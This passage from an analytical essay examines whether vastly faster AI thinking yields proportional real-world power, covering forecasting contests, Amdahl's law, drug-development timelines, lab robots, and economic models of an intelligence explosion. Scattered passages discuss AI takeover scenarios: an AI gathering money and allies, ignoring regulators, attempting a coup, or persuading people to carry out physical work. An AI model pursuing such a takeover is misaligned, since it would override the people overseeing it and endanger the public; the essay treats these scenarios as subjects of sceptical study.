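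Scores would be level if both sides had reached the limit, but also if AI were just passing the human level on its way up. Some evidence suggests that more reasoning still helps. Metaculus compared eight pairs of AI forecasters that differed in how much reasoning they did, and in every pair, the one that reasoned more won. Adding forecasters did not help in the same way. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten.

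Market prices may be closer to the limit of predictability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, which shows them the current market price for each market question. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none had demonstrably beaten the price, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The prices may already have contained nearly everything anyone could know, or these forecasters may not have been good enough to improve on them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how well social events can be predicted but notes that nobody knows where it is.

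None of these contests tests long-range planning very well. Most of the questions resolve within months, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the same skill extends to vaguer questions about the distant future. *The knowability of the future* seems more encouraging. It found that across about a million resolved prediction-market contracts, with horizons from hours to years, events given a probability of, say, 30 per cent happened about 30 per cent of the time, even when the forecasts were made early. But a forecaster who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain would match probabilities to outcomes equally well without being able to predict which days would be wet.

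Planners also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they take a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters. AI can, however, consider more possibilities than people can. Forecasting all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors would be an enormous amount of work for a human team but would only somewhat increase the cost of using an AI, though the results would still be only as good as the individual forecasts.

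### Winning without a long forecast

An AI may not need to see far ahead, because controlling a system can be much easier than predicting it. Suppose errors double every two days, as before, and a planner can push the system back to within 1 per cent of its target every day. The system will drift to at most about 1.4 per cent off target before each correction, even over periods too long to forecast usefully. This requires frequent information, enough power to correct the drift, and corrections that come faster than the errors grow. An AI running a factory or a computer network might have all of these, but one trying to steer a country would have much less control, and other people would be pushing in different directions.

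A planner can also revise its plan after every step. Stockfish looks some way ahead, makes a move and then looks again, without working out the whole game in advance, and nobody needs to predict its moves to know that it will beat a person. Similarly, an AI with an advantage only at middle horizons could collect money, allies and information, which are useful in most possible futures, and decide later how to use them. This is the best objection to Barak and Edelman, because it shows that a long-term goal doesn't always require long-term prediction. They could reply that if each step brings a visible gain, people with AI advisers can take such steps too. The objection is also weaker when a step is irreversible, such as starting a war.

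Small advantages can also compound. Suppose a gambler wins 55 per cent of even-money bets and stakes a tenth of their money each time, the fraction that makes it grow fastest. The money grows by about 0.5 per cent per bet on average, so multiplying it 57,000-fold takes about 2,200 bets. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had made a gain of about this size on the prediction market Kalshi, turning $35 into $2 million in seven months. At a 55 per cent win rate, that would take about 70 bets a week. At 51 per cent, it would take 25 times as many, even with the stake adjusted to the new odds. Speed matters a great deal here because an AI can look for good bets in hundreds of markets every week.

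But the founder did not expect to repeat the feat and reach $200 billion. His AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Compounding works best when there are many separate opportunities, each loss is small enough to recover from, and opponents adapt slowly. An AI attempting a coup would probably get only one try, and a 55 per cent chance of success would still leave it a 45 per cent chance of being caught.

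## Experiments and physical action

A bet on a prediction market takes effect in seconds, but most plans need somebody to grow cells, recruit patients or pour concrete, and those steps take time however quickly the plan was made. The Results premise is that better plans bring proportionally greater results in the world. How far that is true depends largely on how much of a project's time is spent thinking rather than waiting.

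### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same holds for any project. If a fraction *w* of the original time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Suppose a project takes five years, of which four are thinking and one is physical waiting. A mind 10,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about three and a half hours, but the waiting still takes a year, so the project goes only about five times faster.

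| Share of the time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |

If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking ten times faster makes the project 3.6 times faster, and a further thousandfold increase in thinking speed raises this only to about 5. The share of time spent waiting is therefore more important to know than the compute ratio when predicting how long such a project will take. The same arithmetic applies to the shopping trip on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, where waiting takes up a third of the time.

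Amdahl's law covers only speed, but a faster thinker might use the year of waiting to produce a better design. The law also assumes that the project keeps the same steps. People who expect AI to get around delays mostly dispute that assumption.

### Thinkism and the limits on intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, criticises a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building more advanced machines. Kelly expected "not much" to happen on the day after such an AI appeared. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age by reading existing papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and that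 experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly's argument is strong against the prediction of an overnight transformation, but he accepts that a superhuman AI could speed up discovery significantly. Part of the scenario he rejected has also come true. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the structures of most proteins in minutes or hours, although it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

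Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives a more detailed account. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He then borrows an idea from economics, the marginal return, which is how much one more unit of something adds. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei thinks five things could similarly limit the marginal returns to intelligence:

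1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much better than people already do.
4. People impose constraints, such as legal requirements for clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
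5. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

The constraints that people impose would matter less in a conflict. Amodei has in mind an AI that respects the law, but a hostile one could ignore regulators. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and would still lack data that nobody had collected.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He guesses that powerful AI could make biology progress at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be at least a hundredfold acceleration, but he treats them differently because he thinks some delays are constant. A short period has room for only a few rounds of experiments,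 each building on the last, however many laboratories work in parallel. On that view, the factor by which AI speeds up science would depend on the length of the period measured.

### One drug from target to trial

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a good test of where AI saves time because AI helped choose its target and design the molecule. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One program searched patients' genetic and protein data, along with scientific papers, for a protein that, if blocked, might slow the scarring. It ranked a protein called TNIK first. A second program then proposed molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested them.

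The dates in the table come mainly from Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022), Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, and Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), which reports the company's plans. Phase I tests safety, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II is the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, and Phase III is a larger trial to confirm that it does.

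| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | Mid-2019 to early 2021 | About 18 months |
| Laboratory and animal tests before the first human dose | To November 2021 | About 9 months |
| First human doses and Phase I | To spring 2023 | About 18 months |
| Phase IIa, with 71 patients | To August 2024 | About 15 months |
| Interval before Phase III | To September 2026 | About 25 months |
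| Phase III, with 320 patients (planned) | To December 2029 | About 39 months |
| Application and approval (hoped for) | To September 2030 | About 9 months |

AI clearly shortened the first stage. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) also puts that stage at roughly 18 months. Early drug discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years according to Insilico Medicine (2026), and 3 to 5 according to a review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. AI therefore saved between one and three and a half years. Since the whole path takes about eleven years, AI has made it between 10 and 30 per cent faster. Even if the software had found the target and designed a finished molecule in an afternoon, approval would still have taken more than nine and a half years.

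Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work leading to a candidate molecule, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Proffitt calls the design of the Phase III trial surprisingly traditional. Patients will take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors will know which.

Treatment accounts for little of the delay. It lasts 12 weeks in Phase IIa and a year in Phase III, or about 15 months in total. Insilico has allowed 26 months to recruit the 320 patients for Phase III, at about 50 hospitals and clinics. The two-year interval before Phase III was not biologically necessary either, though a second Phase IIa trial was under way in the United States. More money and more hospitals could shorten both recruitment and the interval, and an AI that was good at organising people might help, but it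 could not observe the effects of a year's treatment in less than a year.

The AI also could not have learned enough by studying the earlier results harder. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose (95 per cent interval 10.9 to 185.9). Among the 17 on the placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6). The two intervals overlap, and only a trial with more patients can show how large the benefit is.

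A more effective drug would need a shorter trial, though. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. A drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients, by a standard result in statistics. If recruitment time shrank in proportion, Insilico would finish recruiting in six and a half months instead of 26, which would halve the length of Phase III. Regulators might still want more patients to check for side effects. Amodei notes that COVID vaccines took only nine months to win approval, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

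### Success rates

AI may also help by reducing failures. In a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, described by ProMarket, 80 to 90 per cent succeeded in Phase I, compared with a historical norm of about half. About 40 per cent succeeded in Phase II, which is typical for the industry. At these rates, about 34 of every 100 molecules entering Phase I would get through both phases instead of 20, which is a valuable gain but far less than a hundredfold one.

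Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a similar pattern among small drug companies. Their AI-enabled programmes had a 75 per cent success rate in Phase I, well above that of comparable programmes, but did about as well as others in Phase II. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports more optimistic Phase II figures from the data firm PitchBook, with success rates of 40 per cent for AI-focused companies and 29 per cent for the industry, but the AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. None of these analyses has enough Phase III results to judge.

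The difference between the phases makes sense if AI is better at chemistry than at explaining disease. Chemists can check many of a molecule's properties before testing it in people, but researchers have to run trials in patients to learn whether blocking a protein helps them. Roland reports that drug development as a whole has slowed, matching its longest duration of the past decade, partly because trials take longer to enrol patients.

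### Hands and robots

Somebody also has to carry out the experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI advice helps people with little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of the time, with their biological safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the skills needed to build a virus. The main outcome was how many completed the three central tasks.

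Four of the 77 people with AI managed it, as did five of the 76 without. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group finished this task about six days sooner and generally got further through the others. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

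AI made a much clearer difference when the work was done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Novices evidently find it easier to read good instructions than to carry them out by hand. But the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and it tested models that are now more than a year old. It also provides little evidence about an AI that can direct trained scientists or robots.

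Some laboratories now let AI control their robots. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google system that designs molecules, plans experiments, runs them on a liquid-handling robot and uses the results to plan the next round. It keeps an updated model of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm and the amount of liquid in each container, and checks every instruction against it to avoid collisions and other errors. In one search, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. More reasoning about the first results might not have exposed the mistake. Google calls the system a research prototype, and people still review the designs and supervise the robots.

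Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models to Eve, a robot scientist originally built for drug discovery. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes how Eve identified questions about baker's yeast, proposed experiments, evaluated the results and refined its knowledge, producing new biological findings. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) reports on a visit to Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company where robots have replaced the laboratory benches and a model writes entries in the lab notebook.

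These systems save time experiments used to spend waiting for people. A robot that works 168 hours a week can do about four times as much as an equally fast person who works 40, and an AI that reads results at three in the morning can start the next experiment immediately. This gain requires very little compute, but it depends on the machines working. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that graduate students have to fix them when they fail.

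### Factories, chips and robots

An AI that needed more laboratories, computers or weapons than already existed would have to get them built. Chip factories are among the slowest facilities to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production, and its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months. Even in a finished factory, an advanced chip typically takes around three months to go through more than a thousand processing steps, most of which have to happen in order.

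Other building projects are finished much faster. Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car factory in January 2019 and delivered the first cars that December. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, saving time by using an existing building and chips that had already been made. Building times vary largely because of differences in permits, money, suppliers and whether there is an existing building to use, so today's times are not physical minimums. A brilliant planner could probably build faster, but hardly 10,000 times faster.

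Robots are still scarce compared with people. Companies installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, roughly twice as many as ten years earlier, and about 4.7 million were in use worldwide. Most are arms fixed in one place that repeat a single task. Robots could eventually build more robots, so their numbers could grow exponentially. But a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which would take a decade at one doubling a year, or ten months if AI cut the doubling time to a month. Nobody knows how short the doubling time could become, and it matters far more here than how fast the AI thinks.

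### How much can be inferred from little data?

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known reply to people who think an AI would have to wait for experiments. In a world where the average person is as clever as our brightest few per cent, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit of information per second. The message stops after six weeks, and the next part arrives ten years later. Scientists realise that the messages are successive pictures of a world with different physics, and they work out many of its laws from the first three. Humanity is living in a simulation run by slow, rather stupid aliens. People eventually talk their way onto the aliens' internet, email designs to laboratories, and trick somebody into mixing the vials that arrive in the post. The vials contain tiny machines that build better machines, and all of this takes three days in the aliens'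 time.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the available evidence. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

The computational physicist titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, objects that the film doesn't contain the necessary evidence. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from the wind to measure the attraction between two objects. The film shows only things falling downwards, which could be explained by a constant force from the ground or by a camera on an accelerating spaceship. The essay also includes computer-generated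 pictures of an apple and some grass. No amount of thought could have derived the law of gravity from them, because the software that made them didn't include it.

titotal is right about evidence, but Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would think of the theory, not that it would know the theory was true. Thinking of it early is useful, because it tells the AI what to measure. A real AI would also start with centuries of published experiments rather than three frames of film. Amodei gives an example of how much people can overlook. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. An AI might find many such discoveries without waiting for a single new experiment.

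The story's timetable is less convincing. Three days for the aliens are half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster. An AI running at 10,000 times human speed would get 82 years of thought in three days, and one on a current Nvidia rack, at 19 times human speed, would get about two months. The story also requires the first batch of vials to work without trial and error. Drug designers with good software still make and test 60 to 200 molecules per programme, according to Insilico Medicine's 2026 announcement.

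### Shortening the waiting or moving it

Choosing better experiments can greatly reduce the waiting. Suppose exactly one of a million hypotheses is true and each experiment takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take 500,000 experiments on average, or more than 9,000 years. Twenty yes-or-no experiments, each designed to rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, would take 20 weeks. *That Alien Message* acknowledges that one bit of evidence can't be expected to rule out more than half of the hypotheses, so no intelligence could reliably find the true one with fewer yes-or-no experiments. Real experiments are noisier and seldom split the hypotheses so evenly.

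Running experiments at the same time can save even more. If none of the twenty depends on another's result, twenty laboratories can finish them all in a week. Amodei thinks most major biological discoveries are independent enough for researchers to pursue many at once. But this needs more equipment, and if the equipment doesn't exist yet, building it uses up some of the time saved. Running experiments in parallel also can't shorten any single one, such as a trial that requires a year of treatment.

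Simulation mostly moves the slow experimental work to an earlier stage. Engineers can simulate an aircraft wing reliably because they already know the physics and have measured the materials. To simulate a human cell, somebody would first have to collect the data and then check the simulation against real cells, whose processes take as long as ever. But once that is done, every later project can use the simulation, so the total time saved may be very large. AlphaFold has already saved many laboratories months of measurement.

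An AI could begin physical work immediately by hiring or persuading people instead of waiting for anyone to build robots. Language models can already out-argue expert human persuaders, and an AI with money might need little persuasion. But it would depend on people who work at human speed, make mistakes and may report suspicious requests. It would also have to share existing laboratories with their other customers. Insilico has used contract laboratories to make and test its molecules for years, and still takes 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate drug.

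## Complementary inputs and the case of AI research

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed, but people can often make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. A chemist with little laboratory time, for example, can think harder about which molecules to make and test fewer of them. The value of extra thinking then depends on how well it can substitute for everything else the work requires, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

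### The same 10,000, very different results

Call the amount of thinking *L*, the amount of all other inputs *K* and the output *Y*. The constant-elasticity production function relates them as follows:

*Y* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *γ* is the weight on the other inputs and *σ* is the elasticity. If thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the other inputs, a cost-minimising firm will use about *σ* per cent more thinking per unit of the others. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use its limit, *Y* = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*).

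Suppose both weights are 0.5, the other inputs stay at 1, and thinking rises from 1 to 10,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10,000), or just under 2. With an elasticity of 1, it is the square root of 10,000, which is 100. With an elasticity of 2, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × 100)², or about 2,550. The last column of the table shows output with unlimited thinking.

| Elasticity | Output with 10,000 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
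|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 2,550 | no limit |

Below 1 the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of one puts a ceiling on output however much of the other there is. Above 1 they are substitutes, and no ceiling exists. (At 0.5 the formula turns into Amdahl's law, with *γ* as the share of time spent waiting.)

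The weights matter too. If thinking accounts for only 2 per cent of spending and the elasticity is 0.5, an unlimited supply of it raises output by 2 per cent. Someone who knows only that an AI does 10,000 times as much thinking as its rivals can't tell whether it will produce 2 per cent more than they do or thousands of times more.

### Weak links

Growth economists apply the same idea to tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used it to model the effect of AI on the economy, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adapts their model to AI research. Production requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. As machines take over some tasks and become extremely good at them, the tasks that only people can do take up a growing share of the cost, until they limit how fast total output can grow. Economists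 call this the Baumol effect. The subtitle of *Past automation and future A.I.*, a 2026 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, refers to how "weak links tame the growth explosion".

Tadepalli derives that if AI can do a share *α* of research tasks and people move to the rest, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research by at most (1/(1 − *α*))^(1/(1−*σ*)). At Tadepalli's central elasticity of *σ* = 0.61, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half of the tasks, 370 when it can do 90 per cent and 130,000 when it can do 99 per cent.

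Extra compute speeds up research very little while there are many tasks AI cannot do. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and already supplies ten times as much labour as the human staff. By Tadepalli's formula, research then runs at 4.3 times the rate of the staff alone, and a thousand times more compute raises this only to 5.9 times. Teaching the AI to do more of the tasks would help far more.

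Older models of research add up everyone's output, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A compute ratio that converts chips into a number of "brains" rests on the same assumption.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

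AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, because they can seldom tell in advance whether a new training method will work. Suppose a company's AI systems begin to supply far more thinking while the chips for experiments stay the same. Whether research speeds up much depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is how easily extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

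Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from AI companies' spending. They collected figures on wages, staff, chip prices and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies responded by using much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that the two are good substitutes.

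They then counted frontier experiments, each as large as the company's main training run, instead of raw compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Yet the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, so they probably couldn't do without the experiments. On this version, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The production function doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

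Whitfill and Wu also calculated chip prices another way, which lowered the elasticity for raw compute from 2.58 to 0.89. Putting all three estimates into the production function, again with equal weights, gives these results.

| Version | Elasticity | Output with 10,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | about 3,200 |
| Raw compute, other chip prices | 0.89 | about 30 |
| Frontier experiments | −0.10, taken as 0 | 1 (no gain) |

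There is a case for each version of the estimate. If only raw compute mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously. However, the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, so the number of possible frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent. A different ratio wouldn't alter the elasticities if it stayed constant, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

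Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, AI can't set off runaway progress by improving its own software unless each discovery makes the next one easier to find. They think this exception is implausible because, if it held, human researchers could have produced runaway progress without AI.

AI research is unusual because both of its inputs, experiments and AI thinking, run on chips. Under the production function, a company with ten times as many chips for experiments and ten times as much AI thinking gets ten times the research effort, whatever the elasticity. Comparing two AI companies' compute is therefore a reasonable way to compare their research capacity, though some of the effort will be duplicated and ideas get harder to find. Dividing a chip's speed by a brain's doesn't measure research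 capacity, because it leaves out the experiments. The two inputs also compete for chips, since a chip that is writing code can't be running an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The case that chips run short only late

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the fullest argument that a shortage of chips would not prevent rapid acceleration. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean AI improving AI algorithms at an accelerating pace with no additional hardware. Sceptics point to other industries, where economists' estimates imply that unlimited labour could raise output by a factor of about 2 to 100. An elasticity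 of 0.7, which one study found for American manufacturing, gives a ceiling of about 5-fold.

Forethought objects to extrapolating so far from these estimates. The ratio of labour to capital in these studies typically varies by a factor of about two, and nobody has tested the formula when one input grows ten-thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI workers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if everyone in the field were as good as its best people instead of its median ones.

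Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-links models, has suggested that this is because a firm can't do much at first with a sudden influx of workers but eventually finds methods that suit its new mix of inputs. This may take a human industry decades, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

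Researchers can also get around a shortage of chips in several ways. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Researchers can also stop unpromising experiments early or extrapolate from small ones. A sceptic would reply that only experiments near the frontier count, and that their number stays the same because frontier models keep growing. Forethought answers that over the past ten years training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments became scarcer, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers was also rising fast.

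Forethought concludes that the elasticity in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that at any value in this range a shortage of chips would matter little until the amount of thinking had grown by several orders of magnitude. It defines a software intelligence explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10 to 40 per cent.

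The choice of elasticity within that range matters more when the increase in thinking is larger. With 100 times the thinking, the production function gives 6 times the output at an elasticity of 0.83 and 10 times at an elasticity of 1, which is a modest difference. With 10,000 times the thinking, the figures are 15 and 100. The argument from processing power is about increases of this larger size, where a small difference in elasticity greatly changes the output.

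The objection about extrapolation is correct, so a ceiling of 5 or 32 shouldn't be treated as a law of nature. But inferring an AI's advantage from its compute requires an elasticity well above 1 all the way from 1 to 10,000, and nobody has measured that either. The elasticity could also fall as thinking becomes abundant. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that carry out a chip's arithmetic. If these run at 50 per cent efficiency, even the best programmer can only double their speed, and further progress has to come from something else.

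### Would the loop sustain itself?

In the year since, economists have tried to work out whether AI contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues trace one round of this feedback. On past trends, 1 per cent more research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient. That adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. For progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, that gain must raise research effort by more than 1 per cent, equivalent to more than about 15 per cent per point.

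Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's experience. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers overestimated, and if the true gain were twofold, it would be only 4 per cent per point. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

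Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration confined to narrow abilities. AI might improve rapidly at work with answers that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but hardly improve at messier work. It would then speed up progress on the measures that AI researchers optimise without becoming correspondingly better at running a business or a campaign. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

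Tadepalli's model has two conditions for an explosion. AI must take on new research tasks quickly enough, because the tasks left to humans would otherwise limit overall progress. It must also produce more research per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, because otherwise the same chips are spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return for each condition, and each return has to exceed 1.

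| Condition | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greater efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| New tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

A return of 1.07 means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain an explosion. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. In 80 per cent of the simulations efficiency was the tighter constraint, and learning its true rate of progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

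The model leaves out chips for experiments, so it can't be used to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, 49 per cent is too high.

### What happened inside AI companies in 2026

METR has produced the most detailed outside assessment so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They measured progress using the company's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

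*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. This counts against a low ceiling on what extra thinking can do, at least near present levels.

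Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published scores can also be interpreted in other ways. The forum user dprkay redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the data fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. And the index relies on well-specified tasks, where Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to appear first.

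OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied by task. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. *Research acceleration* also tracks how much code and how many experiments OpenAI's researchers produce.

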